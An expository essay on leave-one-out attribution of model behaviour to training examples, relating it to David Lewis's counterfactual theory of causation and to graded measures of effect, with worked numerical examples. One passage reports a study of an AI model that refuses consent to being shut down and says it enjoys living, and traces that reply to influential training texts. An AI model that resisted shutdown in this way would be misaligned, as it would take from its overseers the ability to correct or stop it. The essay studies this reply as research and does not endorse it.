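# Leave-one-out attribution of model behaviour to training examples, and causation as a matter of degree

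## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to one training example

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour to examples in its training set. Its simplest and oldest form, leave-one-out attribution, involves removing one example, training the model again on the rest, and comparing the two models. Suppose a language model gives an answer a probability of 0.62 after training on the full set, and 0.60 after training without one web page. The page made a small difference, and the answer would have been likely without it. The philosopher David Lewis used nearly the same test for causes, asking whether the effect would have occurred at all without the cause. His question has a yes-or-no answer, but the natural answer here is a matter of degree, a difference in probability of 0.02.

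### How examples become weights

A model of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier uses its weights to turn a photo's pixels into a score for each possible label. A language model uses them to turn the text so far into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the outputs are too.

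The loss measures how wrong a model's output is. For language models, the usual loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the whole training set low.

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the general procedure. The training program starts with some initial weights, takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient of the loss on them, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process with the next batch. The initial weights and the order of the batches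 are normally random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two runs on identical data with different seeds generally end with different weights. Retraining means repeating the whole procedure from the start.

How much a training example changes a model depends on what came before it, because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. If earlier batches have already made "Warsaw" a near-certain answer to a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, a later page with the same fact has a low loss and barely changes the weights. Had that page come first, it would have accounted for most of the model's learning of the fact. All examples also update the same weights, and later updates partly undo or reinforce earlier ones, so one can't inspect the finished model and find a separate change left by each example.

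A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. If it predicts y as w times x and the loss is squared error, the best w is the sum of x·y over all examples divided by the sum of x². The examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on the line y = 2x and give w = 28/14 = 2. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook picture in which one stray point, at x = 5 and y = 1.2, pulls a fitted line far from points like these. Adding that point here changes w to 34/39, or about 0.87.

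The effect of deleting an example depends on which other examples are in the training set. Deleting (2, 4) from all four points lowers w from 0.87 to 26/35, or about 0.74, a drop of about 0.13. Deleting it from the original three points, without the stray one, leaves w at exactly 2. So no fixed share of the weight is due to that example. The same problem arises in a neural network, which has billions of weights and no simple formula for the best ones.

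Large language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, a law review article on whether such models contain copies of books, explain that the weights store statistical relationships rather than database-like records. For some works, those relationships are strong enough that the model could generate the text again. So a work can be recoverable from a model even though nobody can point to a set of weights that holds only that work.

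### The behaviour as a number

"Behaviour" is too loosely defined to compare across two models, so attribution requires choosing a number to represent it, called the measurement, m. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it the target function in *A Survey of Data Attribution* and list many that are in current use.

For an image classifier and one test photo, m can be the loss on that photo. If the model gives the correct label, "clownfish", a probability of 0.9, m is about 0.11, and it rises as that probability falls. For a language model and a sentence it has produced, m can be the log-probability of the sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the sentence has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their joint probability is 0.1, so m is about −2.3.

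When comparing two answers, the gap between their scores is often a better measure. If "yes" scores 4.1 and "no" scores 3.4, m is 0.7, and it changes sign exactly when the model's preference flips. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)], which compares one answer, with probability p, to all the others combined. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-probability rises by less than 0.1, while the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6.

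Measurement can reveal changes that don't show in the output. If removing one training example lowers the gap from 0.7 to 0.5, the model still answers "yes". Most single examples in a large training set presumably have effects of this kind, if they have any worth detecting.

### The question itself, and its neighbours

The leave-one-out question is what the measurement would have been if training had run in the same way on the same set without this one example. Answering it for one example takes two training runs. Answering it for every example in a set of n takes n + 1, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, with one run on the full set and one for each omission. Averaging out the effect of the random seed takes further runs. An example's effect has a sign as well as a size, because the example can raise or lower the measurement.

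Other research programmes also try to explain outputs, but they study a model that has already been trained. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare these programmes in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. To find out which words of a prompt mattered, a researcher changes the prompt and watches the output. To find out which neurons or layers mattered, the researcher disturbs those parts while the model runs. Leave-one-out attribution keeps the prompt the same and replaces the model with one trained without one of the examples. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this line of work into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They complained that existing methods explained predictions in terms of the model but didn't explain where the model had come from.

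Tracing a model's behaviour to a training example is also easy to confuse with finding the examples most similar to its output. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows users of a music generator the training songs most similar to what they have just generated. The 26 people who tried it liked it very much, and similarity may well be what a musician wants to know about. But a song can closely resemble the output without having made any difference to it, perhaps because many other songs in the same style would have had the same effect.

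Training examples from one class can help a model recognise another. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and examined one image of a fish that both classified correctly. In the simpler classifier, a training image's influence decreased with its pixel distance from the test image, and nearby fish helped while nearby dogs hurt. In the neural network, some of the training images that helped most were of dogs.

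Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, make a related distinction between data that shaped an output and sources that support it. An encyclopaedia article can support a model's answer even if it was never in the training set. They also warn that the most influential past examples are not necessarily the ones to collect more of, because text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it.

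### From regression to language models

Statisticians were deleting data points to measure their influence long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. The classic statement of the method is Cook (1977), *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, a four-page note on fitting a line or plane to data by least squares. Cook proposed refitting without the i-th point and measuring how far the estimated coefficients move, relative to the statistical uncertainty of the original fit.

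One of Cook's examples was a data set relating six economic variables to employment from 1947 to 1962. Deleting 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean conflict, changed the estimate the most. It moved the estimate to the edge of a 35% confidence region, whereas ideally deleting any one point would leave it well inside a 10% region. Deleting the worst-fitting year, 1956, had much less effect. A point's influence can't be judged from how badly it fits, and looking only at the errors of the fit would have missed 1951.

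In least squares, Cook could calculate the result of each deletion algebraically from the full fit, so he needed one regression instead of n + 1. Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, which is the main difference between the old diagnostics and the modern problem. The scale has also changed. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 experiment with 24 data points and 10 parameters, while their own tests on handwritten digits used 55,000 training images. To avoid retraining, they revived the influence function, a formula from 1970s robust statistics that uses the finished model to estimate the effect of a deletion.

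In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) later applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier applications had 300 million. They asked how the model's behaviour would change if a given text were added to the training set, rather than removed from it.

Nobody checks such estimates at that size by leaving texts out one at a time. Yu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe retraining large models for this purpose as computationally prohibitive. They instead fine-tuned a small language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that they knew in advance which documents the model could have learned each fact from. Direct checks exist for small models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional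 Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 texts that its method ranked highest, at most 0.6% of the training set, and comparing the loss on a test sentence before and after. This was done for four test sentences, and removing texts in batches is a coarser test than leaving out one.

### What people want from it

One reason to trace a behaviour to training examples is curiosity about why the model does it, sometimes sharpened by worry. Grosse and colleagues studied a dialogue in which an AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, refuses and says that it enjoys living. Such a reply could be spliced together from training passages or come from something more abstract. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 texts with the highest estimated influence shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little else to do with it.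 For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. The larger model's results seem to me to suggest more than copied phrases, though the researchers could search only a fraction of the training text and analysed the model before the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant.

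Finding bad data is the more everyday use, as Koh and Liang demonstrate. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using records of 20,000 patients. The data contained 24 children under ten, and three of them had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions out of four, and the model began to misjudge children in the test set. Tracing a single wrong prediction back to the training set revealed the fault, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Looking at the weights did not reveal it, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

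That fault was planted in four records, in a simple model, but real faults can be spread much more thinly. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and others to remove toxic language from a small language model by dropping the training documents estimated to contribute most to that language. Dropping the top 10% cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents cut it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, describe an even harder case, in which a model trained on another model's responses picks up that model's unwanted traits even after researchers have filtered out every document that obviously displays them.

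Attribution also matters for credit and payment. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. A photographer or publisher who wants to be paid in proportion to contribution could use the leave-one-out effect of each work as a measure, but outsiders cannot calculate it without help. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that what a data provider can find out depends on how much the developer discloses about the model and its training. Even with full access, the result may disappoint contributors. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), a study of image generators, found that the influence of individual data sources begins to vanish as training sets grow, until some generated images can be attributed to almost no particular source. Each contributor would then receive a share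 close to zero, even though the model could not exist without their combined work.

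## From Lewis's yes-or-no test to a matter of degree

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object that another object regularly follows. He then added, as if it meant the same thing, that without the first object the second would never have existed. Most later empiricists developed the idea of regularity but distrusted the second idea, because nobody could say clearly what makes a statement about unrealised possibilities true. By the early 1970s philosophers had an answer, and Lewis used it in his 1973 paper *Causation* to revive Hume's remark. "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference", he wrote, meaning a difference from what would have happened without it.

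### Closest worlds, dependence and chains

Lewis's account starts from sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), such a sentence is true if some possible world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C doesn't. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the more it resembles the actual world, the closer it is.

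Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at eight, fries it and eats it. If she hadn't cracked it, she wouldn't have eaten it. The closest world where she doesn't crack it matches ours until just before eight, departs from it by one small miracle, and then follows the ordinary laws of nature, so the egg never gets fried. A world where she doesn't crack the egg but still eats it is further from ours, because it would need a miracle for each trace the cracking left, such as the shell in the bin, the raw egg on her fingers and her memory of cracking it.

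Keeping the past fixed also rules out the backwards reasoning that Lewis bans from tests of causation. Such reasoning would make barometers a cause of storms, because if the barometer hadn't fallen, the air pressure wouldn't have been low, and there would have been no storm. For a web page in a training set, the relevant world is therefore one where the page drops out of the data just before training. A world where nobody wrote the page because the events it reports never happened would change too much, since those events would have left traces on many other pages.

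Lewis uses counterfactuals to define causal dependence between events. If c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e causally depends on c when e would not have occurred without c. Distinct events don't overlap, and neither implies the other. Without this requirement, saying "hello" would wrongly count as a cause of saying it loudly, because someone who hadn't said "hello" couldn't have said it loudly.

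For Lewis, an event can cause an effect that does not depend on it. Two assassins take aim at a dictator, having agreed that only one of them needs to shoot. A fires, B sees this and lowers his gun, and A's bullet kills the dictator. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, because B would have fired instead, yet A's act clearly caused it. In his 1973 theory, Lewis defined a cause as any event connected to the effect by a chain of dependences. Here, the bullet's being in mid-air depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's being in mid-air, because by then B has given up.

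### The test applied to one training example

Unlike history, training can be rerun without one of its examples. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* came close to building Lewis's nearest worlds by training 385 image generators, one on a full set of 384 small pictures and the others with a different picture left out each time. All the generators started with the same weights and went through the same batches in the same order. An all-black image replaced the missing picture so that the rest of the sequence stayed the same. But the black image is itself a training example, so deleting the picture outright would give a slightly different model. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) treats the choice of counterfactual as part of what an attribution method estimates.

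Let c be the presence of one page in the training set, and let e be the model's answering "yes" to some question. In the earlier example, where leaving out the page narrowed the gap between "yes" and "no" from 0.7 to 0.5, the answer doesn't depend on the page. For the answer to flip, the page's leave-one-out effect would have to be larger than the gap. If a gap of 0.7 were the sum of the effects of a million examples, the average effect would be less than a millionth. Real effects don't simply add up, but the arithmetic shows why removing one example so rarely changes an answer. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that typical training sets contain millions to billions of examples, and that leaving one out generally has little effect on the model's overall behaviour.

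Removing almost any training example can change an answer that only narrowly beat the alternatives, and removing the only example that contains a fact may well make the model lose that fact. But for most outputs of a model with a large training set, no single example counts as a cause under Lewis's test. This is awkward, because the model would not have given the answer if all the examples were removed.

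Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, illustrate the difficulty with an election in which 101 people vote and A beats B by 56 to 45. Everyone who voted for A contributed to the victory, but no single voter could have changed it. They also imagine a developer, Alice, who trains a classifier to tell vehicles from animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in her training set as animals, so the classifier mistakes a new photo of a car for an animal. Alice corrects one label, trains again, and gets the same mistake. The prediction begins to shift only when she changes the labels of several cars at once. Testing the five examples one at a time therefore misses the fault, even though it lies entirely in them.

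How finely one describes the output also matters. In another experiment, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* sorted 59,984 images of handwritten digits into 190 groups and generated new digits from purely black or white pixels. It removed the influence of each group in turn by switching off the parts of the model trained on it. Of the 3,731 digits generated, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever group was removed, and each of the others changed by at least one pixel for at least one removal. The groups contained about 316 images each, so leaving out single images would presumably have changed fewer pictures. A removal that changes the exact pixels might still leave "the model drew a seven" true.

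Chains of dependence make things worse by counting too many pages as causes. Without the page, training would have ended with slightly different weights, so the model's having exactly its final weights depends on the page. The answer "yes" doesn't depend on those weights if the alternative is a model whose weights differ in the eighth decimal place. But Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, first published in 2000, observes that when we imagine an event away, we don't usually replace it with a barely different one. We imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history". A model with no trained weights would not have given the answer. On that reading, a chain leads from every page that moved any weight to everything the model does. Simple dependence would then make no page a cause of the answer and chains would make almost every page a cause of it, and neither result would help someone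 looking for the pages that mattered most.

### What Lewis added after 1973

Lewis's first theory assumed that causes determine their effects. In 1986 he extended it to causes that only make their effects more likely. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes. Someone turns a dial that makes this much more likely, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause, but it isn't true that the bomb would otherwise have stayed intact, since it might have gone off anyway. Lewis's new condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that an event e depends causally on an event c if, without c, the chance of e would have been much less than it actually was.

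This brings probabilities into the theory, but the result is still a yes-or-no verdict, not a number. Suppose a language model that samples its answers gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.62, and would give it 0.60 if trained without a certain page. The page is still not a cause, because Lewis requires the probability without it to be much lower, and it is only slightly lower. If the probability had dropped to 0.05, the page would have been a cause. Lewis gives no figure for "much".

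The examples that suit this definition are also quite unlike a training set. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* describes a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Without any one of these, he says, the crash would not have happened or would have been very much less probable. The crash depends on a handful of conditions, each close to indispensable, whereas a model learns from millions of pages and could do without almost any one of them.

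Others have turned Lewis's 1986 idea into a measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, write Lewis's causal strength as the probability of the effect with the cause divided by its probability without it, a ratio epidemiologists call relative risk. For the philosopher Ellery Eells, they give the first probability minus the second. Lewis's own definition uses neither formula. In the Warsaw case, the ratio is about 1.03 and the difference is 0.02. The two measures can rank pages differently. A page that raises a probability from 0.001 to 0.011 has a much larger ratio than in the Warsaw case, 11, but a smaller difference, 0.01. Eells's formula, unlike the ratio, has the same form as a leave-one-out effect on a probability.

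Lewis came to doubt that raising an effect's probability is enough for causation. In his example, two terrorists plant unreliable bombs on two flights. One bomb explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster", which it would also have run for the other bomb. The bomb that failed made the headline more probable but didn't cause it. It's hard to say what the parallel would be in a language model, because all the weights together produce each token's probability, and nothing corresponds to the separate bombs that could be inspected afterwards.

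In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis considers more than whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Whether the bottle shatters doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, but exactly when and how it shatters does. Lewis therefore considers many slightly different versions of the cause, which he calls alterations, and asks which version of the effect each would have produced. If a substantial range of them would have produced different versions of the effect, the cause influences the effect. He compares this to finding out how a strange machine works by wiggling one part after another and watching what else moves.

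Some of those movements are tiny. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, so the planet also affects how the bottle breaks. Likewise, nearly every page of training data may shift a probability in some far decimal place. Lewis worried that a test this sensitive would admit a great many spurious causes. He answered that we may ignore negligible differences, and that the contrast between Suzy and Billy is "a big difference of degree".

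Lewis says that influence "admits of degree in a rough and multidimensional way". One can ask how many alterations of the cause make a difference, how far those alterations are from what actually happened, and how much the resulting effects differ from one another. Lewis offers no unit and no rule for combining the answers. A leave-one-out effect is the change in a single measurement of the effect after a single alteration of the cause, its complete removal, so it is at most one point in the pattern Lewis describes.

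An event can also have a great deal of influence even when removing it would have no effect. Suppose a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who obey whoever is senior, advance. Without the major's order they would still advance, because the sergeant has given the same one, but if the major shouted "Retreat!" instead, they would retreat. To look for influence of this kind in a training set, a researcher would have to rewrite a page, say by moving Marie Curie's birth from Warsaw to Kraków, and train a model on the altered version. Alice's corrected labels are a simple case of the same procedure.

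### Effects that were differences from the start

Statisticians developed a graded notion of effect without starting from a yes-or-no test. Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation of potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin built a general framework on it from 1974 onwards. For one patient and one drug, there are two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the patient's blood pressure after taking the drug, and Y(0) is the same patient's blood pressure without it. The effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), which can be defined without asking whether the blood pressure "would have occurred". If the pressure would be 130 with the drug and 138 without, the effect is −8.

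*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies this framework to language models. The treatment is training on a given passage, the outcome is how well the model then predicts that passage, and memorisation is the causal effect of the treatment on the outcome. Leave-one-out attribution has the same structure but lets the outcome be any measurement, including the probability of a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data. Unlike a doctor, who sees only one of a patient's two potential outcomes, a developer who can retrain the model can see both.

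*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) presents Lewis's closest worlds alongside Rubin's differences, using the example of a person who took a drug and recovered. Lewis's form of the question is "Would they still have recovered if they had not taken the drug?" To put it in Rubin's form, count recovery as 1 and illness as 0, and let Y(1) be the person's outcome with the drug and Y(0) their outcome without it. Y(1) − Y(0) is then 1 if the person would have stayed ill without the drug and 0 if they would have recovered anyway. An effect that occurred is counterfactually dependent on its cause when this difference equals 1.

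The leave-one-out effect can also be rebuilt from yes-or-no questions. In the example where leaving out a page shrinks the gap from 0.7 to 0.5, we can ask whether the gap exceeds each threshold with the page and without it. The gap exceeds 0.4 with or without the page, and it never exceeds 0.8. It exceeds thresholds from 0.5 up to 0.7 only if the page was in the training set. This range is 0.2 wide, which is the leave-one-out effect. People normally apply the binary test only at zero, where the answer flips, and the page makes no difference there.

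### How machine learning adopted Lewis

Lewis's name entered machine learning mostly through research on already trained models. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) criticizes interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, for taking the counterfactual theory of causation for granted. One common technique is activation patching. A researcher gives a model the words "The manager" and records how strongly it prefers "is" to "are" as the next word, then runs it on the same words with one internal component set to the value it had for "The managers" and measures how much the preference changes. The justification comes from Lewis's yes-or-no test, but the result is a difference between two scores.

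Mueller distinguishes Lewis's earlier work, which has "a binary notion of whether the effect happens", from Lewis's later work, which has "a more nuanced notion" in which causes influence how or when events occur. Mueller cites Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causal models, for continuous, measurable quantities. For direct and indirect effects, Mueller cites Pearl and the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland.

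*TaCo* (2023), on erasing protected attributes so that classifiers can't detect them, cites Lewis's test in its original form: "had A not been the case, B would not have been the case either". It also mentions his set of worlds with a measure of distance, and lists what the worlds could be for a neural network, such as the possible inputs or the possible settings of a layer's weights. The list doesn't include possible training sets, although Lewis's theory doesn't rule them out. Chakarov and colleagues do treat training examples as causes. They also move explicitly from a yes-or-no notion to a graded one, writing that "we find it useful to consider a quantitative measure of causation". Their measure comes from Pearl, though, and it counts alternative labellings of the data in which one label decides the outcome. The leave-one-out effect can therefore fairly be described as a graded relative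 of Lewis's test, but its formula belongs to the tradition of Neyman and Rubin.

Mueller also rejects the idea that dependence passes along chains. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had not moved. Lewis knew of many such cases and accepted the odd conclusion that the first event is still a cause of the last. If a dog bites off a bomber's right forefinger and the bomber sets off the bomb with his left hand, Lewis counts the bite among the causes of the explosion. Mueller thinks that dependence will rarely pass along chains in neural networks, because so many other paths run alongside any given one.

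An experiment by Mueller shows what researchers can miss as a result. Earlier work had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1 to 3. The trace included an internal feature that promotes the next number, but didn't show what activated it, because the trace kept only components that changed the model's final output. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activity, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for numbers in increasing order. Similarly, a page of training data might help a model learn to recognise increasing sequences and still have almost no leave-one-out effect on the probability of "4", if the model has other ways of reaching that answer.

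### Three quantities that can vary

Calling causation a matter of degree is ambiguous, because at least three quantities can vary. The first is the size of the change in the measurement, which is the leave-one-out effect. The second is the change in the behaviour's probability. The third is the number of further changes needed before the behaviour would depend on the example.

The size of a change in a measurement can differ from the change in an answer's probability, though the two are easy to confuse because the measurement is often a probability. Suppose a model always gives the higher-scoring answer, and a page widens the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" from 0.5 to 0.7 in favour of "yes". The page changes the gap by 0.2 but doesn't change the probability of "yes", which is 1 with or without the page.

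When the model samples its answers, a change in probability can be read as the share of draws for which the answer would change. Suppose the sampling program draws a number between 0 and 1 and prints "Warsaw" if the number is below the model's probability for that answer. The full model prints it for any draw below 0.62, and the model trained without the page prints it for any draw below 0.60. Given the same draw, their answers differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.62. Out of every 62 times that the full model prints "Warsaw", on average 2 would have been a different answer without the page. Pearl's probability of necessity expresses the same idea. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with the probability that a wet garden would have stayed dry without the sprinkler, given that the sprinkler ran. For the page and the answer "Warsaw",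 this probability is 0.02/0.62, or about 3%. The calculation assumes that "Warsaw" occupies the bottom of the range in both models and that both use the same draw. Other ways of sampling could make the answers differ more often.

Work on what philosophers and computer scientists call actual causation treats a single vote as a cause to some degree, based on how many further changes would make the result depend on it. If five other supporters of A had voted for B in the election that A won by 56 to 45, the result would have been 51 to 50, and one more switch would have reversed it. Those five switches are a contingency, a set of further changes that makes the result depend on the vote in question. If the smallest contingency contains k changes, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern give the cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), which is 1/6 for each person who voted for A. *Reconciling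 Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes responsibility as a numerical measure of a cause's strength. The measure also seems to reflect how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people divided responsibility among the players better than a simple counterfactual test did.

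A single page can score differently on the three measures. Suppose that four pages each widen the gap by 0.2, that their effects add up, and that every other page has a negligible effect. Removing three of them lowers the gap from 0.7 to 0.1, and removing the fourth lowers it to −0.1, which flips the answer. Each page then has a leave-one-out effect of 0.2, no effect on the probability of "yes", and a responsibility of 1/4. If the gap had started at 0.1, each page would still have an effect of 0.2, but removing it alone would flip the answer, so its responsibility would be 1.

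### More of a cause, or a cause of more

Lewis was willing to say that Suzy's throw is "much more of a cause" of the shattering than Billy's. Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself comes in degrees, and about what would measure those degrees if it does. So if one page has a leave-one-out effect of 0.4 and another has an effect of 0.2, that doesn't by itself show that the first is twice as much a cause of the answer.

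*Strevens's Counterexample to Lewis's "Causation as Influence", and Degrees of Causation* (Goh, 2020) builds on a scenario that Michael Strevens devised to refute Lewis. Sylvie and Bruno fire identical balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it, and Sylvie aims so that her ball will ricochet twice and then hit it. The balls collide in mid-air and swap paths exactly, so Sylvie's ball breaks the jar and Bruno's flies off. If Sylvie had not fired, Bruno's ball would have broken the jar at the same moment and in the same way. Strevens concluded that, by Lewis's standard, Sylvie's shot had no influence on the breaking and did not cause it, which seems wrong because her ball hit the jar.

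Sungho Choi replied that Strevens had overlooked some alterations. Changing the mass of Sylvie's ball just before the collision would change how the jar breaks, so a chain of influence does lead from her shot to the shattering. Goh accepts this but asks how much of a cause her shot then is. He counts at least four kinds of alteration to Bruno's shot that affect the jar: its timing, its direction, and the mass and shape of the ball. Sylvie's shot influences the jar only through chains, and Goh argues that a chain of influence is only as strong as its weaker link, which in this case allows only two kinds of alteration. So by Lewis's standard, Bruno's shot is more of a cause than Sylvie's. Goh thinks Sylvie's shot is at least as much a cause as Bruno's, and that a judge would make them share the damages equally.

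The count isn't very convincing, because one could group the kinds of alteration differently. Goh's reply to an objection matters more for attribution. The objection is that nothing would have changed without Sylvie's shot, while without Bruno's the jar would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different manner. This is a leave-one-out comparison, and Goh denies that it shows who was more of a cause. In his counterexample, two assassins poison a president's coffee. One poison is meant to cause heart failure, and the other, somewhat later, respiratory failure. The poisons neutralise each other, but the president is allergic to another ingredient of the heart poison and dies of respiratory failure at the moment when the other poison would have killed her. Without the respiratory poison, she would have died earlier, of heart failure. Removing the heart poison would have changed neither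 the time nor the manner of her death, even though it is what killed her.

All these cases involve a backup, something that would produce the same effect if the actual cause were missing. Training sets are full of backups, such as the many pages that give Marie Curie's birthplace. So a page's leave-one-out effect can be zero even if the page helped produce an answer, and small even if it contributed a lot. Goh's verdicts rest on intuition. Someone who cares only about what would change if a page were removed can reasonably ignore them, but a court deciding who owes what to whom could not do so as easily.

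Other philosophers treat degrees of causation differently. Goh cites Kaiserman, who speaks of degrees of causal contribution. On this view, two shots can contribute equally to causing one event without the event being caused twice. Braham and van Hees propose their own measure of degrees of causation and discuss one way it resembles Lewis's theory. James Woodward doubts that influence can define what a cause is, but suggests that it could help distinguish among causes, since some are more specifically connected to their effects than others.

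However this dispute is settled, leave-one-out effects support the more modest claim that the page with an effect of 0.4 caused a larger change in the gap than the page with an effect of 0.2. Both pages may well be causes in the ordinary sense, each of the change it produced. But calling one page twice as much a cause of the answer "yes" would require a rule for dividing a single answer among all the pages behind it, and two retrained models don't provide one.

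Negative effects show the difference between the two readings most clearly. Suppose that including a page narrowed the gap by 0.3, so that the model answered "yes" in spite of it. It's unclear where the page belongs on a scale from less to more of a cause of the answer. Comolatti and Hoel mention that some authors call a negative difference a preventive cause, while others don't count it as a cause at all. But if −0.3 is read as a change in the measurement, it means that the page worked against the answer, and by more than a page with an effect of 0.2 worked for it.

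## The standard definition and its choices

A leave-one-out effect compares two trained models, and its standard definition fits on one line. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it in essentially this form:

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

D is the training set and z is one example in it. The function θ represents the whole training procedure, which takes a set of examples and returns trained weights. So θ(D) is the model trained on all of D, and θ(D without z) is the model trained on everything except z. The measurement m turns each model into a number. The definition assumes that training on the same data always gives the same weights, which is true only if the random seed stays fixed.

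The formula does not specify the scale on which m measures the behaviour, or how much the second training run should have in common with the first. Both choices can change which examples are rated as important.

### Why papers that measure loss reverse the sign

A positive effect means that including z raised the measurement m. An example with a positive effect is helpful if m is the probability of the correct label and harmful if m is a loss. Suppose an image classifier gives the correct label, "clownfish", a probability of 0.9 after training on the full set and 0.8 after training without one photo. The photo helped, but its effect on the loss is 0.105 − 0.223 = −0.118.

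Papers that measure loss therefore often subtract in the opposite order. Hammoudeh and Lowd define leave-one-out influence as the loss without the example minus the loss with it, which gives the photo an influence of +0.118. They call an example a proponent if its influence is positive and an opponent if it is negative. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) subtracts in the same order for groups of examples. Reversing the subtraction is equivalent to keeping the standard formula and setting m to the negative of the loss.

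Anyone comparing two papers has to check their sign conventions, because a flipped sign turns a list of the most helpful examples into a list of the most harmful. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* defines influence as the change caused by removing an example, so an example that supports a behaviour gets a negative number. Koh and Liang's central formula gives the rate at which the test loss changes as an example gains weight, which is also negative for helpful examples. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, put a minus sign in front of this formula so that positive means helpful. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) notes that some definitions also include a factor of one over the number of training examples, which Koh and Liang's omits. That factor rescales every effect equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

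### A model that predicts the mean of 2, 4 and 9

Suppose the training set is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model always predicts their mean, which is 5. This model is simple enough to retrain by mental arithmetic. The measurement is its prediction.

| Number left out | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect | Still more than 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.5 | yes |
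| 2 | 6.5 | −1.5 | yes |

For the behaviour "predicts more than 4", only 9 passes the binary test. The model without 9 predicts 3, while the models without 4 or without 2 still predict more than 4. Yet all three numbers affect the prediction. The test's result also depends on how one describes the behaviour. The full model also "predicts less than 6", and for that behaviour only 2 passes, because the model without 2 predicts 6.5. Each number's effect on the prediction is the same under both descriptions.

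The effects sum to zero, as they do for any mean, so they can't be shares of the prediction. Each value's effect is its difference from the mean divided by n − 1, where n is the number of values, and the differences from a mean always sum to zero.

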